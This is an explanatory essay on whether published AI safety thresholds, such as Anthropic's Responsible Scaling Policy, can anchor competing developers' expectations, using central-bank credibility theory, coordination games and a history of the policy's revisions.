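# Can announced safety thresholds anchor expectations among competing AI developers?

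## What it means for a safety threshold to anchor expectations

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, documents that explain in advance how they will deal with dangerous abilities in their models. The core of a safety framework is a list of capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the developer has said it will act, for example by adding safeguards, delaying a release or pausing. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

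A safety threshold guides the company that sets it, and it may also guide that company's competitors. A developer has less to fear from slowing down at some level of danger if it expects its rivals to slow down there too, and a published threshold might create that expectation. Central banks have long tried to do something similar by announcing an inflation target. They want firms, workers and investors to plan around the target even in years when inflation is above or below it. When people do so, economists say the target has anchored their expectations.

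### One threshold and its promised response

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, public promises of the form "if our model can do X, we will do Y before going further". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these commitments as protocols that trigger specific responses once a model reaches a predefined threshold.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from July 2026 contains a typical if-then commitment. The condition is an AI system that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. For such a system, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a package of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

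Part of the package restricts how the model is used. Classifiers, which are filters that run alongside the model, monitor what users type and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of weapons-related information. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways around the filters. The rest of the package protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without filters. Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls when it first switched the package on. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights are a very large file, so a thief would need a long time to move them out, and the unusual traffic would reveal the theft.

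That first use came in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed the protections, but its policy also required them for any model it could not yet show to be sufficiently far below the threshold. It reserved the right to remove them if later tests were reassuring. Other developers reported similar uncertainty that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In practice, then, a developer may respond without knowing whether its model has crossed a threshold. Competitors see only that response, which may sometimes come without any crossing.

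Anthropic also gave up fairly little in this example. It reported only a moderate increase in computing costs from the filters, and it released the model. A company would give up far more by stopping training or withholding a product, and rivals would most need to believe promises to do those things.

### Inflation targets, forward guidance and the test of an anchor

An inflation target is a rate of inflation that a central bank publicly commits to achieving. Forward guidance is a central bank's public statement about its future interest rates, sometimes tied to a date or an economic threshold. For example, a bank might commit to keeping its rate unchanged until unemployment falls below a given figure. Forward guidance therefore concerns the bank's own conduct rather than an outcome in the economy, as an inflation target does. An AI developer's if-then commitment also concerns its own conduct,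 so it is closer in form to forward guidance with an economic threshold than to an inflation target.

Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, defined "anchored" expectations as "relatively insensitive to incoming data" in his speech *Inflation Expectations and Inflation Forecasting* (Bernanke, 2007). Suppose inflation stays above the public's long-run expectation for a while. By his test, expectations are well anchored if that long-run expectation hardly changes, and poorly anchored if it rises considerably.

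Suppose the inflation target is 2 percent and a jump in oil prices pushes inflation to 5 percent for a year. Expectations are anchored if the public still expects about 2 percent inflation ten years ahead, but not if it now expects 4 percent. This matters because, in Bernanke's account, a single rise in energy prices causes lasting inflation only if people come to expect more inflation and build it into wages and prices.

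Central banks want expectations to be insensitive to news, but Bernanke noted that this stability helps only if the expectations lie near price stability. Similarly, AI developers who are certain that every rival will race, whatever the news, have stable expectations, but no safety threshold has anchored them. Anchored expectations here are beliefs about the longer run that stay close to an announced target when short-run news is bad.

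For AI developers, the bad news might be that a competitor has trained a much stronger model than anyone foresaw, or has released one before finishing its safety tests. A rival whose expectations are anchored would still expect that competitor to apply its promised safeguards at the threshold. Economists can measure inflation expectations by surveying households and forecasters, or by comparing the yields of ordinary and inflation-indexed bonds. Bond yields don't show what one AI company expects of another, so anchoring is harder to check among AI developers.

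Credibility is a related but narrower idea. It is the degree to which others believe the announcer will carry out the announced response. A promise that is credible when announced but loses that credibility at the first setback has not anchored expectations.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard account of how such promises fail. It describes time inconsistency, in which a promise worth making today may not be worth keeping when the time comes.

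Kydland and Prescott's inflation example starts from a relation that many economists accepted at the time, in which unemployment equals its natural rate plus a constant times expected inflation minus actual inflation. Inflation therefore lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected, and only for a while. Kydland and Prescott left the relation in symbols, but for illustration, suppose the natural rate is 5 percent and the constant is one half, so that each point of inflation above expectations cuts unemployment by half a point. Suppose also that the harm to society equals the unemployment rate plus one sixteenth of the square of inflation, so that mild inflation does little harm and high inflation does a lot.

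| Inflation people expect | Inflation the bank delivers | Unemployment | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5 |
| 0% | 4% | 3% | 4 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | 6 |
| 4% | 0% | 7% | 7 |

The bank promises zero inflation. If people believe it, keeping the promise leads to a loss of 5 and breaking it to a loss of 4, so the bank breaks it. With these numbers, 4 percent inflation is the bank's best choice whatever people expect. People can work that out, so they expect 4 percent from the start. The bank then delivers 4 percent, because delivering zero when people expect 4 would push unemployment up to 7 percent. Society ends up with a loss of 6 instead of 5, because inflation is higher than under a kept promise and unemployment is the same.

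The bank in this story wants what the public wants, and Kydland and Prescott stressed that it isn't shortsighted. But by the time it acts, people have already formed their expectations, and nothing makes the bank consider how its present choice shaped them. Kydland and Prescott proposed binding the policymaker to a rule. Kovner (2026), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, compares such a commitment device to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast, and counts central bank independence as one. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* finds the same problem in bank regulation and taxation.

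A developer's promise to pause has a similar problem. It is easy to make while the threshold is far off, but harder to keep once a model reaches it, because by then the company has paid for the training and faces pressure from customers and competitors.

If Kydland and Prescott's assumptions held in full, a central bank's announcements would hardly matter, because people would know its incentives and predict its conduct from them. Bernanke found that framework less helpful when the structure of the economy keeps changing and the public does not fully know what the policymaker wants. People then have to learn from what they see, and both statements and past conduct can change their beliefs. Competing AI developers look more like Bernanke's case, since they know one another's aims imperfectly and the technology changes from month to month. An announcement could therefore change what rivals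 expect, though a broken promise could undo that effect.

### Believing the announcer, believing the others, and acting

Another of Kydland and Prescott's examples shows a complication that is hard to see in their inflation model. A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, and it would rather not pay for dams and levees there. If people were sure the government would never provide that protection, they wouldn't build there. But each builder expects that if he and others put up houses, the government will protect them, so they build and the government then pays for the levees.

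Someone deciding whether to build on a flood plain has to predict both whether the government will protect the area and whether others will build there, because a government might well leave a single house unprotected but would find it much harder to abandon a town. The decision to build is separate from both predictions. An announced safety threshold can likewise change what people believe the announcer will do, what they believe others will do, and what they do themselves.

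Suppose three developers, A, B and C, are competing, and A announces that it will withhold any model that crosses the biological-weapons threshold until adequate filters are running. Even if B fully believes A, it learns nothing directly about C, which has promised nothing, unless B has some reason to think C will follow A's lead. B's decision also depends on what B wants. If B dislikes the danger and fears only being left behind, it will hold back once it expects both A and C to do so. If B mainly wants to be first, A's delay is an opportunity, and the more credible A's promise is, the more reason B could have to speed up.

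In the inflation model, people's actions follow their beliefs much more closely. Someone who sets wages or prices wants to forecast inflation correctly and gains nothing by acting against a forecast she believes. Evidence that the public trusts central banks therefore mainly helps show whether people believe an announcer, and is a weaker guide to how a competitor will use that belief.

This distinction also affects how to interpret what AI companies do. A developer that adds filters soon after a rival does may have come to expect restraint across the industry, but it may equally be responding to a law, its customers or its own test results.

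### A central bank, a developer and a regulator

Searches found no published work comparing AI safety thresholds with inflation targets, so the comparison is this reference's own. The closest paper found, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), draws on bank regulation instead. It adapts six mechanisms for AI developers from Basel III, the international rules meant to keep banks able to absorb losses. An index of the recent rate of AI progress would trigger tighter requirements when capabilities were surging and looser ones in calmer periods.

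The table sets three kinds of announcer side by side. "Failure" means that the announcer does not do what it said it would.

| | Central bank | AI developer | AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Short-term interest rates and, through them and with a delay, inflation | Its own training, releases and safeguards | Rules and penalties for developers within its legal reach |
| Who must believe it | Firms, workers, households, investors | Rival developers above all | Every developer under its rules, each of which must also expect it to enforce them on the others |
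| Can outsiders observe the target? | Yes, in published price statistics | Only in part, since the developer runs many of the tests | As far as the law opens models and test results to inspection |
| Who punishes failure | The legislature behind its mandate, and investors who demand higher interest | Customers, staff and public opinion, and regulators where the promise has become a legal duty | Legislators and courts |

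The developer's column is weakest on observation and punishment. Williams and Freund, reviewing Anthropic's policy in early 2026, objected that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its reports. On punishment, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites Anthropic's May 2025 policy revision, which outside observers described as weakening several commitments. No external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. Law has begun to change this, and Williams and Freund note that developers' frameworks served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

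There is also no single number for everyone to watch. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that companies' policies share no common threshold for what counts as a dangerous capability. A developer that wants to know where its rivals will stop therefore has to read each rival's policy, whereas a wage negotiator needs to remember only one inflation target.

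A regulator could set one line for all the firms within its reach, but it too may be tempted to relent once a valuable AI model exists. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) examines that temptation in a mathematical model of a regulator that restricts how far a developer may advance. It counts a policy as time-consistent only if the regulator could never do better by abandoning it, even after events the policy should have prevented. The only policy that meets both this condition and a robustness requirement is a speed limit that adapts to what the developer has done so far, so in theory a regulator can choose a rule that it will still want to keep.

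Some proposals come closer to an inflation target by announcing an outcome. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses a plan from the AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may incur, for example at 1 percent a month. No statistical office publishes a figure for this risk, so third-party assessors would have to judge it. It is also unclear how much delay a company would need to stay under the cap because, as Gan points out, that depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody yet knows.

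The columns differ most in what each announcer controls. When inflation runs above target, a central bank can raise interest rates until it comes down, and Bernanke credited the improved anchoring of American expectations to monetary policy that had in fact lowered inflation and kept it fairly stable. A developer can't control the danger that its rivals and the public care about in the same way, because that danger depends on the actions of many developers, as Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy. A closer monetary parallel would be a country in which a dozen banks each issued part of the currency and announced their own inflation targets. Any one of them could do exactly what it promised and the laxest bank could still drive up prices, unless the first bank's example changed what the others did.

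## The case for public thresholds: a shared line lets rivals hold back together

Supporters of public thresholds think one developer's example can change what the others do. Holden Karnofsky set out their case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a year after he had helped METR develop the idea. He began by arguing that people who expect AI to become dangerous soon and people who expect that to happen late or never can accept the same if-then commitment, because it requires little more than some testing until a model nears the threshold.

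Karnofsky's main example, which resembles Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold, is a model that could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagined someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The threshold might be a more than 10 percent chance that this person would succeed with the model's help. A developer that could not reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and terrorists from getting the model itself, should not release the model or even keep it.

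Karnofsky thought such commitments could create a "race to the top". If companies can release powerful models only with strong safeguards, the company that builds good safeguards fastest can release first, so developers compete on safeguards too. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, described the beginnings of this inside companies in a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). In his experience, writing such a policy leads a company to hire more security and safety staff than it otherwise would, because its leaders see that unfinished safeguards could delay a new model. METR helps companies write these policies, so Painter knows them well but also has a stake in their success. The race to the top depends on every serious competitor accepting a similar condition, since a rival without one can skip the safeguards and release first.

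Karnofsky himself did not expect voluntary promises "to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities". He wanted companies to try them so regulators could later write into law the ones that worked.

### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments gave AI developers a common occasion to set their thresholds. Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

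Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold. They also agreed to explain how they had chosen their thresholds, and to seek advice from trusted outsiders such as their home governments.

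The companies thus agreed to set thresholds but not on where to set them. Each could define its thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimated risk or by the safeguards in place, and could revise its approach if it published the reasons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds. Those thresholds did not yet exist, so companies had to write their frameworks without them.

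### Focal points and the assurance game

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can coordinate without an agreement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Grand Central was a focal point, an outcome that people choose because each expects the others to choose it.

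Schelling applied the same idea to restraint in war. Enemies could keep to a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would leave them guessing how much, where and in what circumstances. Developers might likewise stop at a public safety threshold without any contract between them, as long as they all understood it the same way.

A small game shows when this would help. Two developers are approaching the same threshold, and each can either hold, which means pausing until its safeguards are ready, or race past. The numbers are invented, and each entry is the developer's own payoff.

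| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other does not. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither developer gains by switching alone.

The developer's choice depends on *p*, the probability that its rival holds. On average, holding is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so holding is better when *p* is above 2/3. A developer that puts *p* at 0.5 expects 2 from holding and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both held. If the rival's public promise raises *p* to 0.8, holding is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the developer holds, though only its expectations have changed. Those expectations also need to be anchored, because if bad news about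 the rival pushes *p* back down to 0.6, the developer races again.

Restraint is harder with more competitors. Suppose a developer has four rivals and gets 4 from holding only if all of them hold too. The chance that all four hold must still exceed 2/3. If they decide independently, each must hold with a probability of about 0.90, since 0.90⁴ is roughly 2/3. A probability of 0.8 was enough with one rival, but with four it gives only a 41 percent chance that all hold. A shared line could help in a way that separate promises don't. If all four base their decisions on the same line, their choices tend to match, and in the extreme case where either all hold or none does, a probability just above 2/3 is enough again.

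If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from holding, whatever the value of *p*. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both held. An announcement can still raise *p*, but even a developer certain that its rival will hold does better by racing. Announcements alone can therefore bring about restraint in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

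A prisoner's dilemma can sometimes turn into an assurance game. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that when the same parties meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation in each party's interest. A developer that races past one threshold may find that no rival holds back at the next.

Even in the assurance game, a promise alone is weak evidence that a developer will hold back. A developer that secretly intends to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival races, so it also has a reason to promise restraint. Rivals learn more from steps that would make little sense for a developer planning to race, such as building expensive safeguards early or letting outsiders watch its training runs.

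### Which game the developers are in

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. On this view, the technology is so dangerous that each state would rather cooperate if it could count on the other to do the same.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that even firms interested only in profit can be in this position. In their mathematical model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a pause to full speed, while safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone. If the danger is high, the only equilibrium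 is pacing, in which firms that are level with each other advance no faster than safety does. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria. A public threshold would matter most in that middle range, where the firms could sustain restraint but need a way to settle on it.

The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is less favourable. In each round, unsafe development earns a player more whatever the other does: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. Unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each over a whole race, while two who never do can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss. Once the risk passes about 13 percent, both would do better if both were safe, even though unsafe play still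 earns each of them more in every round.

These results depend on assumed payoffs. Nobody has measured the real ones, which probably differ between thresholds. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons misuse raised its computing costs only moderately, so a developer gains little by going without such filters. But a company that alone automated AI research might gain an enormous lead, so its payoff for racing alone could be closer to 5 than to 3. If so, public thresholds would work best where developers give up little by holding back.

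### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), turned the idea of a shared line into a procedure. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of these tests, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models and withholds related research.
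3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safety precautions.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Most safety frameworks lack the third step. An ordinary if-then commitment concerns the developer's own models, whereas in this step competitors also stop in response to one company's test result. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ mainly in who makes the developers comply.

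| Version | What holds developers to it | Who monitors them | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody formally, though employees may blow the whistle | Profit or prestige may outweigh the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers themselves | It may break antitrust law, and a developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | Agreements with one auditor, which tests everyone's models | The auditor | Developers may not trust one body with so much power |
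| Required pausing | Law | A regulator | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

The voluntary version relies mostly on beliefs about what rivals will do, while penalties also change the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 5, a penalty of 2 brings it back to 3 and restores the assurance game. Alaga and Schuett liked the voluntary version least. They thought the mutual auditor came close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept, and that the law should eventually require pauses.

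Antitrust law also gives public thresholds an advantage over private deals, because competitors that agree among themselves to stop work may be illegally restricting competition. Alaga and Schuett suggested that each company could instead make its own commitment without discussing it with the others, much like Schelling's meeting in New York. They acknowledged that no empirical evidence yet supported the benefits of their scheme, and warned that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its competitors back.

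### How far the published thresholds agree

Companies can coordinate on a threshold without talking only if their published thresholds match. METR's latest count, from December 2025, covers 12 companies' safety frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. Seven have both a capability threshold and a condition for halting development, both of which a shared pause would need. The count predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

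The dangers that recur most often across the frameworks are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The frameworks agree most closely on biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers founded, compared six members' frameworks in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). It found slight variations on one core threshold, which a model reaches when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use biological threats.

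The variations still matter, as the wording that METR and the Frontier Model Forum collected shows.

| Company | Who gets the help | What the help is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Online resources of 2023 |
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools |
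| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |

OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, while Amazon's moves as public tools improve. Suppose a competitor releases a model that gives novices substantial help. An equally helpful Amazon model might then add little to what is already available and stay below Amazon's threshold, but it would exceed OpenAI's. None of the companies has said exactly how much help is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that this leaves developers to use their own judgment. xAI's main threshold for biological and chemical weapons instead requires its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, which tests how well the model refuses rather than what it can do.

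The companies' thresholds differ more on cyberattacks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's lower threshold and Google DeepMind's only threshold describe roughly the same harm, but OpenAI judges a model by what it can do, while Google DeepMind judges it by how much extra damage it would lead to. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had deferred setting a cyber threshold, and in February 2026 it dropped the category from its policy.

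For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues found that a single threshold based on the pace of AI progress could cover all three companies' wording. They could not derive a numerical threshold for biological weapons because there was too little evidence. They also warned that when thresholds are hard to compare, a company can claim to match its competitors' commitments while applying weaker ones, which puts pressure on the competitors to weaken theirs.

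Developers also keep changing their thresholds. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, though some still lacked numerical thresholds. Revision makes sense when the science is young, but rivals cannot easily settle on a threshold that keeps changing. In Schelling's terms, the frameworks are still closer to "some gas" than to "no gas", because developers broadly agree on which dangers need a threshold but much less on where to set it.

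### Coordination or copying

Similar frameworks need not mean that companies expect restraint from one another, since companies might have written them to meet a common deadline or borrowed the text from a common source. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, the year of the French summit. Painter said that February that some companies were still publishing theirs that week. Even so, six signatories had published none when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

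Painter also describes a good deal of borrowing. METR advises many of the companies, and a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights has influenced many of their security rules. He said that on security, companies mainly need to know "what is common in the commitments that other companies are making". The biological threshold came closer to deliberate coordination, because the Frontier Model Forum based its account of the consensus on discussions among member companies and outside experts.

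Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, recognises that it depends on its rivals. Anterola and colleagues quote the company's statement that its framework will protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations provide similar protection. But a company can believe that and still expect its rivals to race. Evidence of coordination would have to show that a developer held back at a threshold only because it expected others to do so, and similar documents can't show that.

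Copied wording could still become a shared reference point, just as Grand Central Station can work as a meeting place without anyone negotiating over it. Painter described the frameworks as a "pseudo-standard" that lets people compare the safety plans of very different companies. For now, copying and the summit deadline explain most of the similarity between the frameworks, so the frameworks alone are weak evidence that any developer expects the others to stop.

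### When the shared line is in the wrong place

A shared line can also mislead everyone who follows it. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied this danger with central banks partly in mind. In their model, many people each choose an action, which they want to suit the true state of the economy and to be close to what others choose. Each person has some private information and sees one public announcement, and both contain errors. Because everyone sees the announcement, it is a good guide to what others will do, so people rely on it more than its accuracy deserves, and any error in it pushes all their actions in the same wrong direction.

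The size of the effect depends on how much people care about matching one another. Suppose the announcement and the private information are equally accurate, so that someone who cared only about being right would weight them equally. If people instead care three quarters about matching others and one quarter about being right, in the model they give the announcement 80 percent of the weight.

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that openness is usually beneficial in the same model. Making an announcement more accurate does harm only if the variance of its errors is more than eight times that of each person's private information. He thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any private person. In the example with equal accuracy, the average squared error is 0.68, compared with 1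 if there were no announcement. Ideal use of both sources would reduce it to 0.5, so people lose part of the possible benefit but are still better off with the announcement. Morris, Shin and Tong replied to Svensson, calling his comment an important contribution that opened a debate about the size of the effect.

Svensson's defence is weaker for AI thresholds. A developer that announces a threshold tells its rivals what it intends to do and where it thinks serious danger begins. It knows its own intentions well, and Morris and Shin also thought that central banks could usefully coordinate beliefs about their own plans. But nobody knows very precisely where the danger begins, and a developer may learn more about that from testing its own model than from any public threshold. AI developers could also do without a public signal, which Svensson noted is hardly possible in monetary policy. Assuming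 the same concern for matching others as before, his formula implies that an announcement less than half as precise as private information leaves people worse off than no announcement would.

A line set too high could encourage a cautious developer to continue after it had begun to worry about its own test results, because its rivals were still going. One set too low could make developers pause over harmless models and then stop taking the line seriously. However, matching others brings society a large benefit in the assurance game, whereas Morris and Shin assumed it brings none in itself. Two developers that both stop at a slightly misplaced line may still do much better than two that race. Anterola and colleagues propose making the common threshold a minimum, so that any company may stop earlier, but a company that does so because of its own tests may be the only one to stop.

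## The case against: a lone promise fails when the threshold arrives

Sceptics doubt that any company will be willing to stop alone. They see a voluntary threshold as cheap talk, the game theory term for a statement that requires no sacrifice and does not bind the speaker. A developer earns goodwill by announcing a threshold, but when a model reaches it, the developer will pause only if breaking its word would do it more harm.

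Siméon Campos, founder of the French non-profit SaferAI, objected to Anthropic's first policy within weeks of its release. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he argued that the approach lacked core parts of ordinary risk management and let companies promise more than they delivered. How serious this is depends on what a company loses by breaking its word.

### What a reputation is worth

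Robert Barro and David Gordon studied that loss in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983). In their model, Kydland and Prescott's central bank, which is tempted to create surprise inflation, faces the same public year after year. People who have been fooled stop believing the bank, so it has to weigh the gain from one surprise against the trust it would lose.

In a simple form of the argument, a good reputation is worth V to the bank in each period, and the bank gives each period d times the weight of the one before, where d is between 0 and 1. A bank that breaks its promise loses V in every later period. Today, those losses are worth dV for the next period, d²V for the one after, and so on, for a total of dV/(1 − d). The bank keeps its promise if the one-time gain from breaking it is no more than that total.

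In the earlier inflation example, breaking the promise of zero inflation reduced society's loss from 5 to 4, a gain of 1. Once people expect 4 percent inflation, the loss is 6 every year instead of 5, so V is also 1. The bank then keeps its promise as long as d is at least 0.5. With the same V, a more patient bank with d = 0.9 would resist any one-time gain up to 9.

For an AI developer, d depends on patience and on the chance that its reputation will still matter next year. Suppose a company discounts the next year by 5 percent and sees a 5 percent chance that the race will end before then, because one developer gets so far ahead that nobody's distrust can hurt it. Its d is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9. If the company raises its estimate of that chance to 47 percent, d falls to about 0.5, and the largest temptation it can resist shrinks from about 9 to about 1. The company is as honest as before,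 but it expects to benefit from honesty for fewer years. The gain from breaking the promise probably grows at the same time, since a lead is worth most near the end of the race. Reputation therefore gives the least protection to thresholds for the most powerful systems.

This calculation also assumes that lost trust never returns. In Barro and Gordon's model, people distrust the bank for only one period, which lowers the limit to dV. Even at d = 0.9, that limit is too low to sustain a promise of zero inflation, so the bank can credibly promise only a rate somewhat above zero. By the same logic, others may believe a developer's promise of moderate safeguards but doubt its promise to stop.

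Unlike a central bank, a developer can also avoid declaring that a threshold has been crossed, or rewrite its promise before a model crosses the threshold. Both possibilities have mattered for Anthropic's policy, which has the longest history of any safety framework.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set out the safeguards each level required. The company said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, cited this commitment and replied that the conditions were very clear, and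 that anyone who had read the policy could hardly have missed them.

He also pointed to Anthropic's promise to work out, by the time it reached ASL-3, the conditions that would halt scaling after ASL-3. The pause had an exception, which Williams and Freund describe as narrow, for an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless competitor was close to causing a catastrophe. Anthropic also kept the right to revise the whole document.

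### What the later versions changed

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the eight versions that followed. The table sorts the main changes under "better measurement", "clarification" and "loosening". A few fit none of these headings because they made the policy stricter.

| Version | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic must argue that a model is far from each threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance | Better measurement |
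| 2.0 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Better measurement according to Anthropic, but also a loosening |
| 2.0 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more testing, no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | Loosening |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and two thresholds for AI research instead of one | Clarification, partly stricter |
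| 2.1 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Loosening |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Loosening, which Anthropic called minor |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause, and the strongest safeguards become recommendations to the whole industry | Loosening |
| 3.0 | Regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals | Better measurement |
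| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Clarification, with some change of substance |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Faster research thanks to AI does not count if overall progress is steady or slowing | Clarification that narrows the threshold |
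| 3.4 | At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Loosening |

Several of these changes could be classified differently. When Anthropic doubled the interval between tests, it gave the sensible explanation that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. But on its policy page (2026), Anthropic also admits that its latest tests were three days late and that some left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. A rival could reasonably conclude that Anthropic missed a deadline and then moved it.

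Version 2.1 removed the second promise that Hubinger had cited. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in discrete levels, and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, it activated ASL-3. In the same month, version 2.2 added the exemption for insiders. Anthropic argued that an attacker seeking biological weapons was more likely to get past the filters than to steal a model, and that the few employees capable of theft made little difference to the risk. The argument may be right, but Anthropic eased the requirement shortly before having to meet it.

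Even the April 2026 clarification is hard to classify. Anthropic wrote on its policy page that neither of that month's two text changes significantly altered the substance, but in the changelog it described "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. One of the two changes was a statement that the company could still pause even where the policy did not require it.

The new weapons threshold in version 3.3 requires a more capable model but covers less destructive weapons. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold concerned AI that could significantly help, for example, a moderately funded team with expert support make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. It now concerns AI that could replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists in making weapons about as destructive as COVID-19 or worse.

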